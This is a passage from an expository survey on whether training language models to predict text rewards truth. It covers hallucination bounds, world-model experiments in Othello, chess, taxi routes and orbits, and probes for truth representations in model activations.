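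The case that next-token prediction rewards truth is stronger when one fact affects many different texts, as the fact about glass affects what people write about telescope lenses and Roman jars. A model that has stored only "technical authors say no" can't predict what people write about either.

The same is true of arithmetic. A corpus contains far too few multiplications for a model to predict new ones by remembering old ones. To predict what a competent author will write after "4,817 × 2,396 =", it has to find the product, or something very close to it. The general argument is that predicting text well requires modelling whatever produced it, which is often the world. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 for a strong version of this, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Dalla Riva summarises it, varied tasks, large networks and a preference for simplicity push networks toward a shared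 statistical model of reality. He also describes a 2026 challenge by Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent agreement between networks was an artefact of their scale. The agreement that held up was about which items are close neighbours.

This argument seems right, but it applies best where authors' words depend on the facts in many separate ways. When authors mostly copy one another, copying produces the text, and a good model of that text would be a model of how a story spreads.

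### Likelihood and truth

Lopez-Paz (2026) goes further in the essay *Against All Likelihood* and rejects likelihood as a guide to truth, arguing that being probable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a statement to be true. Improbable things happen every day, as when someone wins a lottery, and repetition alone makes a statement probable, even a false one. If a corpus repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model trained on it would learn to answer "Berlin" because that answer would lower its log loss.

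The lottery example is weaker than the Berlin one. Before the draw, a forecaster should give every ticket a tiny chance, including the one that will win. Once the context includes a report of the result, a good language model will give the winner's name a high probability. The example shows that a model can't predict a fact without evidence of it, which is true of any method.

Lopez-Paz also argues that a network can reach low loss without learning the rule that produced its data. For example, it can learn to add three-digit binary numbers perfectly and still fail on four-digit ones, because a lookup table fits the training data as well as the rule for carrying does. This counts against the claim that good prediction requires a model of what produced the text. Good prediction requires such a model only if the text is too varied for any shortcut to work.

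Accuracy can even improve while loss gets worse. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 49% and 10% to the correct answers to two yes-or-no questions. It gets both wrong, and its average loss is 1.51 nats. If further training changes these probabilities to 51% and 1%, the model gets one question right, but its average loss rises to 2.64 nats because log loss is very high for confident mistakes.

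Lopez-Paz proposes invariance in place of likelihood. Following Nozick's later work, he argues that an objective fact stays the same across perspectives, so we should believe what independent sources agree on. He suggests asking a model the same question in several contexts, such as from the standpoint of different professions, and keeping only what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

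On the windowpane question, this procedure would probably make the model decline to answer, since the casual and technical contexts lead to different answers. That is better than repeating the myth, but the model would be withholding a correct answer it has. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that contexts within one model aren't independent sources and can't expose an error shared by its whole training corpus. He also accepts that predicting text is a valid way to acquire broad knowledge. He names the scaling hypothesis as the main objection to his view, which holds that a model with enough data would encounter every correlation in every setting and wouldn't need a separate principle of invariance. He responds that the world keeps producing new settings.

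He writes that "Paris is the capital of France" is "not true because it is probable; it is probable because it is true." This is correct, but it also explains why likelihood tracks truth as well as it does when people know what they are writing about.

### Common misconceptions and personas

Researchers have known for years that language models repeat falsehoods that are common among humans. The standard reference is TruthfulQA, a test that Lin and colleagues published in 2022. Krestnikov (2026) summarises the finding in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. We would expect this behaviour from an objective with no built-in preference for truth. The finding is weak evidence about current models, because developers now train them further after next-token prediction, which reduces some of these errors.

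In 2024, Joshi and colleagues connected truthfulness in language models to "personas", types of author that a model learns to recognise. The windowpane numbers help explain why a next-token predictor might learn such types. Suppose an anonymous author has just written that glass doesn't flow. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that this author is technical rises from 25% to 61%. If the text then turns to a second popular misconception, on which casual and technical authors have the same error rates as before, the probability that the author gets it wrong falls from 61% to 34%.

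A model that makes this inference treats accuracy as a trait that some authors have, and can use evidence of it on one subject to predict what they will write about another. This might also explain how a model could become more truthful on subjects where nobody corrected it, if further training made it answer as a careful author would. But the trait helps only where careful authors know the answer, and only if their writing has something in common that a model can recognise.

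### Correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers

In real text, true statements may be more common than false ones, or better written. Krestnikov removed these advantages by training small transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in some corpora, while in others they came from one false rule that he applied to every problem of a given type.

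He then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of what it gave to the correct solution and every incorrect one that his procedure could have generated:

share = P(correct) / ( P(correct) + Σ P(incorrect) )

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would have a share of 50%. The table also shows a more common measure, pair accuracy, which is how often the model prefers the correct solution to the one incorrect solution that appeared in the corpus, after adjusting for length.

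| Parameters | Share against random errors | Pair accuracy against random errors | Share against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a share of 59.0% against random errors. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models of every size did not favor the correct solution. The figures in the last column are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, these figures rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

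Pair accuracy makes the preference look about four times as large. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong and that a typical error can take any of 12 forms, but it can't predict which form the error will take in a given problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each incorrect one about 4%. The correct solution then wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model gives correct and incorrect solutions the same total probability. Krestnikov misread pair accuracy in this way in an earlier version of the paper. When he replaced one false rule with two, pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, and he took this as evidence that models prefer answers that are simpler to describe. But the correct answers' share of the total probability stayed at about 48%, so he withdrew the claim.

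Small models spread some probability over strings they never saw, so the low shares of the smallest models don't mean that they preferred errors. Even when Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on related problems with no errors, its share was only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model. On a second corpus, the preference for correct solutions appeared at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million. In models of a different design with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was 55% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent rule.

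Log loss doesn't reward even this modest preference. Half of the solutions in the corpus are wrong, so the best prediction gives half the probability to wrong solutions. The extra nine points must come from how the networks learn, presumably because a correct method is easier to learn than a collection of unrelated errors. Part of the effect might also come from how the preference is measured. A model that has learned the errors imprecisely may put some probability on wrong solutions that aren't on Krestnikov's list, which would raise the correct solution's share.

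The result seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. Krestnikov tested this by making the form of the error depend on a single digit of the problem. In models with 418 million parameters or more, the share of the correct solution fell to between 43% and 45%. At 474 million, the size he examined most closely, the correct solution still had more probability than the particular error that the corpus would have contained. He couldn't tell whether the models had moved toward the false system or had just become less confident in the correct one. In an exception to the main result, correct solutions had a 55.6% share at 86 million parameters against a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

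The myth about windowpanes resembles the consistent rule more than the random errors, since everyone who believes it gives the same wrong answer for the same reason. The model's preference then depends on how often each answer appears in the corpus. When 60% of the solutions in the corpus followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%.

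Real falsehoods can conflict with other text. If glass flowed, for example, old telescopes would go out of focus, and astronomers would write about it. Nothing else in Krestnikov's corpora conflicted with the false mathematics. He also tested models on Wikipedia paragraphs, making half of the training text false by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models again showed no preference for the original. But a consistent swap leaves most of the relations between statements intact, so it also avoids the kind of conflict that might expose a real falsehood.

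### Errors from a corpus without errors

A model can also produce falsehoods that nobody wrote. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that good text predictors will do this even if every statement in their corpus is true. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. As an example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

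The proof divides plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Imagine a test in which half of the items come from the corpus and half are random errors, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test if we count a text as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the model gets a fraction u of the test wrong, the probability that it generates an error is at least

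2u − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in reality.

To see why this holds, suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what it generates. Now suppose it wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a fifth of the corpus. If δ is small, the model must put about a fifth of its own probability on texts below the threshold. Each valid text there gets at most 1/|E|, so when errors far outnumber valid texts, most of that fifth goes to errors.

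Training on log loss tends to make δ small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities down or up would lower its loss. A model that avoids errors on facts it can't learn must therefore be worse at predicting text. For example, a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would predict the text of obituaries very poorly.

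Birthdays are a natural example of such facts, because no pattern connects a person to a date and there are 364 wrong answers for every right one. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the fraction of them that state a fact appearing only once, and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If s is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples will be wrong about birthdays at least 18% of the time. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the fraction of things seen exactly once. Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar bound in 2024, for models without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

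The bound doesn't apply to everything a model might be asked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear in the training data many times. The bound is also not a claim that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product, because later training can make a model stop imitating the corpus. (They argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this by rewarding guesses.)

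These errors differ from repeating the myth about glass. A model that gives each of the 365 dates an equal probability represents its own ignorance accurately. The falsehood is in what the model reports, when it picks one date and gives it as the answer. The objective encourages this because the training text usually has a date at that point.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply that the transformer architecture itself causes hallucination. They call transformers "coherence engines", which continue patterns of words without representing objects or facts. Where the training text is sparse, they argue, a transformer has to fill the gap with something plausible. Its token probabilities reflect how common similar text is rather than knowledge, and it can't withhold an answer because it must always produce another token. They conclude that only an external system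 that checks claims against a store of facts can prevent hallucination, and report that one they built stopped all false answers in their tests.

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that no model can recover a birthday that its corpus doesn't contain, and an external source is the obvious remedy. But the proof by Kalai and colleagues applies to any well-calibrated predictor of text, not only to transformers, so a different architecture would have the same problem. A transformer can also produce "I don't know" as easily as a date. Ackermann and Emanuilov object that this would be just another learned pattern. But if a model produced it whenever it lacked the relevant information, and only then, the pattern would do what an abstention is supposed to do.

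Their broader claim, that transformers represent only associations between words, doesn't follow from the training objective. Training a model to predict text can reward it for representing whatever the text is about, as the multiplication example shows. Experimenters can investigate whether trained networks contain such representations by examining the networks' activations.

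## Do next-token predictors build world models and use them?

It is hard to check whether a language model has an accurate picture of everything its corpus is about, because nobody has a complete list of the facts to compare it with. Board games avoid this problem because a game transcript is a short string of moves, and the rules determine the exact position after each one. Experimenters can compare that position with what they find inside a network.

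### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can change the colour of discs placed much earlier, so it is hard to tell which moves are legal without working out the colour of every disc on the board.

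In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. Each move was an arbitrary token for the square played, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours or that discs had colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

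They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares. A slightly more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe misclassified 26% of squares in an untrained network, so the low error came mostly from the network's training rather than from the probe computing the board itself from traces of the moves.

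To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked a square and adjusted the activations x until the probe reported a different state for that square:

x ← x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss with the desired board as the correct answer, and α is the step size. This is gradient descent applied to the network's activations instead of its weights. Later layers tended to undo a single edit by using unedited information, so the experimenters repeated the edit in each layer from the middle of the network onward.

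If the network's predictions depended on the edited board, they should have matched the legal moves on that board. Measured this way, predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. On boards that could never arise in legal play, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is more convincing because no transcript leads to those boards, so the network could not have memorised which moves to predict. Othello-GPT had therefore built a world model and was using it to choose its outputs.

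Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg simplified this picture in 2023 by finding that a linear probe works if it classifies each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of as black or white. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes how this made it possible to edit the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations. These terms make sense given the objective, because the network predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, whatever their colour.

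Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. When trained on the full set of random games, each predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard also used linear maps to align the activations of different models, and found that the models had learned very similar features. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide. The similarity shows that the features aren't an accident of one network, but networks trained on the same transcripts might also learn the same shortcuts. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of their attempts failed, far more than the roughly 0.2% that two independent 0.1% chances of error would produce.

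### Random games and expert games

Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on games from human championships. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misclassified about 9.4% of squares. This may be partly because log loss does little to reward a model for distinguishing illegal moves from bad ones when the players are experts. Experts never make illegal moves and hardly ever make terrible ones, so both have a probability close to zero.

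Suppose a position has eight legal moves and a model mistakes an illegal move for a ninth. If the players choose at random, the model gives each legal move a probability of 1/9 instead of 1/8, which adds ln(9/8) = 0.118 nats to its loss. If the players are experts who choose one of two good moves 99% of the time, the model spreads the remaining 1% over seven moves instead of six, which adds only 0.01 × ln(7/6) = 0.0015 nats. The same mistake therefore adds about 76 times as much loss in random games as in expert games.

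Predicting expert moves takes more than knowing which moves are legal. Li and colleagues measured how much each square in a network's internal representation of the board affected its top prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the network trained on expert games, presumably because good moves depend on the whole position.

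The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were about 140,000 expert games and 20 million random ones. Yuan and Søgaard trained each model on 20,000 games of one kind or the other. Among models with no earlier training on language, those trained on expert games made illegal predictions 5% to 18% of the time, compared with 24% to 38% for those trained on random games. Experts concentrate on a few moves, and a model can learn to name one of those without knowing what else is legal, so the legality of a model's top prediction is a poor measure of how well it knows the board.

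### Correct turns from a wrong map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of this problem. The game is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and play continues until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet its predictions are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Its log loss on random games would also be almost perfect, since ignoring the board adds to the loss only when the board affects the next token. A transformer can also reread the whole transcript before each move, so it doesn't have to work out how full a column is until that matters.

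A better test has to look further ahead. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, implies that if two positions are really different, some sequence of moves is legal in one and illegal in the other, though it may be long. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same position and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the model finds the continuations that tell them apart.

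They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each training example contained a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". Some models trained on the shortest routes, some on the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and some on random walks. To test how well the models handled detours, they sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with a random legal one and let it continue from there.

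| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with noise | 100% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, and a probe could read its current intersection from its activations with 91% accuracy. But when each turn had a 10% chance of being a detour, the model almost never reached its destination by a valid route.

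Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a map from the random-walk model's routes. To make the routes fit, they had to include streets in impossible directions and flyovers over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to Manhattan's. So the model's mistakes were not just random errors in using a correct map.

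The compression scores may make the models look worse than they are. The test counts a turn as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%, so a model fails if it gives a turn 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another. The detour test has no such threshold, and the random-walk model did well on it. Even when three quarters of its turns were detours, 74% of its routes were valid.

The results seem to depend mainly on the kind of training data. A driver who always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so a model can predict that driver's turns perfectly without learning how to recover from one. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. There were about ten times as many noisy shortest routes as plain ones, yet the model trained on the noisy routes handled detours slightly worse. The results for Othello were similar. The network trained on random games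 did well on the new tests and on detours, while the one trained on expert games did badly on both.

### Kepler or Newton

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity, which also governs the tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them.

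The inductive bias probe tests which patterns a model learns easily. It trains the model further on a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the true state of the world, then checks how the model generalizes to new cases. For Othello, the experimenters randomly assigned 0 or 1 to each board and trained the model on a few examples. A model that relies on the board state should give the same answer for any two game transcripts that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. The experimenters repeated this with many random datasets so that the result did not depend on any one pattern.

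The orbit model had 109 million parameters and trained on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means that predictions match the truth exactly). But the inductive bias probe showed little sign that it extrapolated from the planets' masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

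F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers. On one sample of solar systems it found that the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and on four other samples it found four other formulas, all equally meaningless. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a network that had the true state as its input.

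The test may have been harder than it looks. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the planet's mass, m₁, is almost impossible to infer from positions alone, although the force is proportional to it. Training a model to predict positions can't reward it for representing something that hardly affects them. But this can't fully explain the result, because a model that had learned the rest of Newton's law would still have predicted a force that falls with the square of the distance.

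Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to several design choices. The orbit model's input divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the untrained network had no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear readout of a token's position had an R² of only 0.86, and a model can hardly work out the distance between objects without accurate positions. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up as the model continued an orbit, so they added random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the model to correct for such errors. The resulting model predicted orbits better than the best version with tokens.

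This was still not enough to produce Newton's law. With a context of 100 positions, the activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions, the activations encoded the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

It is easy to see why a short context has this effect. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

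next = 2 · current − previous + acceleration · Δt²

A model given only two positions can hardly predict well without calculating the acceleration, which amounts to the force for a planet of fixed mass, whereas a model given a long history can fit a curve instead. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and didn't edit the activations, so they showed directly only that the network represents the force. Still, it is hard to see what else the two-position model could be using.

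The models with longer contexts also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the training objective favoured Kepler's method, and Newton's appeared only when the designers removed the information that Kepler's relied on. Kepler's method is accurate as long as nothing disturbs the orbit. If a passing star knocked a planet into a new orbit, a model based on force should be right again as soon as the star had gone, while a curve fitter would still be using points from the old orbit.

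Something similar may be happening in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to output the full board, the boards often contained mistakes but implied exactly the right set of legal moves. The researchers describe the models as recovering "enough of" the board to predict the next move, which is all the objective had rewarded.

### Boards that don't affect the moves

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for failures. They trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random games, and three contained games by strong players or chess programs. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the model to give equal probability to all legal choices, so it had to learn only the rules. The third and fourth were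 the first two with an added output that had to report the position of every piece.

A model is sound if it never answers a legal sequence of moves with an illegal one. Models trained on the largest datasets seemed close to sound, with at least 99.75% legal moves on test games. An adversary then played against the models, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound, and against the next-token model trained on ten million random games, the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random.

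The next-token model trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did much better. The adversary beat it in just under 40% of games that began with openings from the training data. That rose to 67% when Balogh and Jelasity began games with 20 random legal moves instead, and to 86% when they began with 60. The model had seemed reliable partly because its moves brought games back toward positions like those in its training data.

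Even then, the Lichess model lost to the adversary less often than the random-game model did, which also complicates the idea that random games teach the rules better. One reason may be that the experimenters always took the model's most probable move. A model trained on random games gives perhaps 30 legal moves a probability of about 3% each, so a small error can make an illegal move the most probable. A model trained on human games usually gives one move a much higher probability than the rest, so it can avoid illegal moves without accurately separating them from legal ones.

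Training models to predict all the legal choices helped less than one might expect. Many of these models failed once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. A network that tracked the pieces and applied the rules should not fail at that point.

Balogh and Jelasity tried an attack that chose moves to make a linear probe misread the board position from the network's activations. If the network used the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, corrupting that board should have been an effective way to cause illegal moves, but the attack was often no better than playing at random. Among the models trained on the three largest datasets, 81% to 98% of the illegal moves this attack produced were also illegal on the probe's board. In those cases, the activations contained the information needed to rule out the move, but the network made it anyway.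 Training models to report the board as a second output barely changed how often they made illegal moves.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of their models. This conclusion may be too strong, because they read the board from the last layer, where a network has little left to do except choose a token. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT from the middle layers onward. The chess models might use the board in earlier layers and still carry it, unused, in the last. Balogh and Jelasity also found that changes that would improve the probe's reading were almost at right angles to those that would improve the next-token prediction, but most pairs of directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Editing the board in the middle layers would be a better test of whether the models use it.

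Even so, the board state that the probe could decode didn't reliably control these models' moves, so they had built a world model without reliably using it.

### Several sets of rules at once

Human writing contains conflicting accounts of the world, as the windowpane texts do, but most of these experiments use a single set of rules. Chawla and colleagues trained small transformers on mixtures of two games played on the same kind of board. In one variant of Othello, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs. In another, a move deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and players can place a disc next to any of their own.

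The networks used much the same model of the board for each game. Experimenters could edit a network's representation of the board in one game using a probe trained on another, almost as effectively as with a probe trained on that game itself. In a third variant, they kept the rules of Othello but scrambled the names of the squares. The network's representations of the two versions differed only by a rotation of its activation space.

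The first variant is hard to tell apart from standard Othello, because the same sequence of moves is often legal in both games for a long time but leads to different boards. On such transcripts, the network tracked both boards, and its two representations differed most on the squares where the boards were most likely to differ. A small circuit in the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers estimated which game was being played. Before intervention, 48% of the probability that the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games went to moves legal in standard Othello. Steering the circuit could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

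With the deletion variant, transcripts that fit both games are extremely rare, and only about 19 of 20 million random games would still be ambiguous after ten moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network such transcripts, a probe read the standard Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the deletion board with only about 67%. The network could represent deletion boards well in ordinary deletion games, but here it represented the standard board well and the deletion board poorly. Representing the deletion board accurately as well would have improved predictions in almost no training games.

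If language models work similarly, we would expect them to store one copy of what conflicting accounts share, and to keep a second account available only if it is useful often enough. But the experiments used equal mixtures of two simple games, while a real corpus contains many accounts in very unequal amounts.

### From board games to frontier models

The positive results are relevant to large models in that they show next-token prediction can produce a world model that a network uses. The negative results show that good predictions and successful probes don't guarantee that a model will use its information in unfamiliar situations.

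We can learn much less from the failure rates. These networks were tiny by current standards, and each learned from one narrow kind of data. The taxi models learned only from routes, whereas a language model's corpus also contains maps, addresses, news of road closures and stories about getting lost, all of which depend on the same streets. More data also made the chess models more reliable. But human writing resembles the expert games more than the random ones. People seldom write down what is obvious, or what would happen if someone did something pointless, so ordinary text might leave gaps that a random sample of situations would fill.

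Vafa and colleagues also tested some full-sized language models in their 2024 paper, on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and scored 21% on the compression test. The eight models tested, all now more than two years old, scored between 8% and 53%.

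*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time. When they had to be right on repeated tries at every variant in a family, they averaged 86%.

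Independent errors account for some of this drop. A system that makes them 3% of the time will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time, even if nothing is wrong with its understanding. Kelly and colleagues also built each family around a question that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts, so the test is weak evidence of how often models fail on easy questions in general. 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception, which a model trained only on text wouldn't face.

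The pattern still resembles the one in the small models, with very high average accuracy but failures when the question changes slightly. We can't infer from this whether next-token prediction caused the failures, because the tested models had been through every stage of training, including reinforcement learning on human preferences and on checkable tasks. Any of these stages could have created the inconsistency or removed much of an earlier one.

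## Do language models represent what is true apart from what people say?

A network can represent an Othello board without representing whether any sentence about Othello is true. Ordinary text contains true and false claims, but a model may be able to predict the text without representing which claims are true. In the windowpane corpus, it only needs to represent what the current speaker would assert, and that doesn't identify the technical answer as the correct one.

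Herrmann and Levinstein look for what they call an internal representation of truth. This is a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with a degree of confidence, and helps determine the model's output.

### Why a text predictor might tag sentences as true

Such a tag could lower the loss if true statements tend to appear with other true ones, and false with false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on pairs of simple statements. With probability ρ both statements in a pair were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that detects an error in the first statement can stop expecting the correct answer in the second. When the number of possible answers is very large, this reduces the loss on the second answer by

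−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

which is 0.693 nats if half of the pairs are correct and 0.056 nats if 99% are. The models first memorised the individual facts. Only later did their activations separate correct statements from incorrect ones.

"Correct" here means the answer that the training text gives most often. If most authors repeated the myth that the glass in old windows sags, the same mechanism would label it as true.

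It is also unclear how strongly false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of news articles in which annotators labelled 2.1% of events as certainly false, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this kind usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so the sentence "The dam did not burst" could be true and still contain an event labelled false.

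### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief. Accuracy means that the representation matches the facts on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. Coherence means that it rates a sentence and its negation as opposites, gives paraphrases the same rating, and also works for combinations of sentences. Uniformity means that the same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Use means that the model relies on it when producing outputs. For example, if we changed a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, its advice about what to carry in the rain should get worse.

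A probe that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023 met the first standard but failed the second. It classified true and false statements with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probe on other negated sentences.

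Negations are easy to add to a dataset, but other confounds are harder to remove. Experimenters have to train and test probes on settled facts, and most settled facts are also widely believed and easy to verify online. High accuracy on such facts can't show whether a probe detects that a statement is true, widely believed, or easy to verify.

### How truth probes work

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to find a truth representation without telling the probe which statements were true. They gave a model both a statement and its negation, and trained a probe to assign them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the probe's loss as the average of

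(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. The resulting probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers.

But many properties other than truth satisfy this formula. A probe that gives the windowpane myth a probability of 1 and its negation 0 has a loss of zero, and so does one that gives the reverse. A probe for "a casual author would say this" would also have zero loss, provided the description fits exactly one sentence in each pair. Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, proving that arbitrary probes can achieve the same loss. They also showed experimentally that the method fails to find a model's knowledge when some other feature is more prominent.

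Marks and Tegmark (also in 2023) used labelled statements instead. One of their methods subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, which gives a direction in activation space. Moving activations along this direction could make a model label a false statement as true, which is some evidence that the model uses this direction.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked how much of the original result a classifier could reproduce from wording alone. The original probes, trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, scored 0.97 on Spanish translations. The wording classifier scored 0.49, where 0.5 is chance, so the probes had clearly detected more than wording. Probes trained only on "larger than" did much worse on "smaller than". The wording classifier got all of these "smaller than" statements wrong, presumably because it had learned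 that true statements put the larger number first. The probe for a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, so it was probably making much the same mistake, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model scored only 0.55.

The results also depend on which layer of the network is probed. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes in the early layers got almost all the negated statements wrong, while probes in the middle layers generalised well. An early-layer probe may only detect that a city and a country belong together, which makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. This could explain part of the failure that Herrmann and Levinstein found.

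### True answers and expected answers

Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so the true answer is usually the one the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that a probe trained only on such cases could be detecting either the truth or the expected answer. If a task calls for a false answer, the probe may label true answers false and false ones true, even though the model still represents which answers are true.

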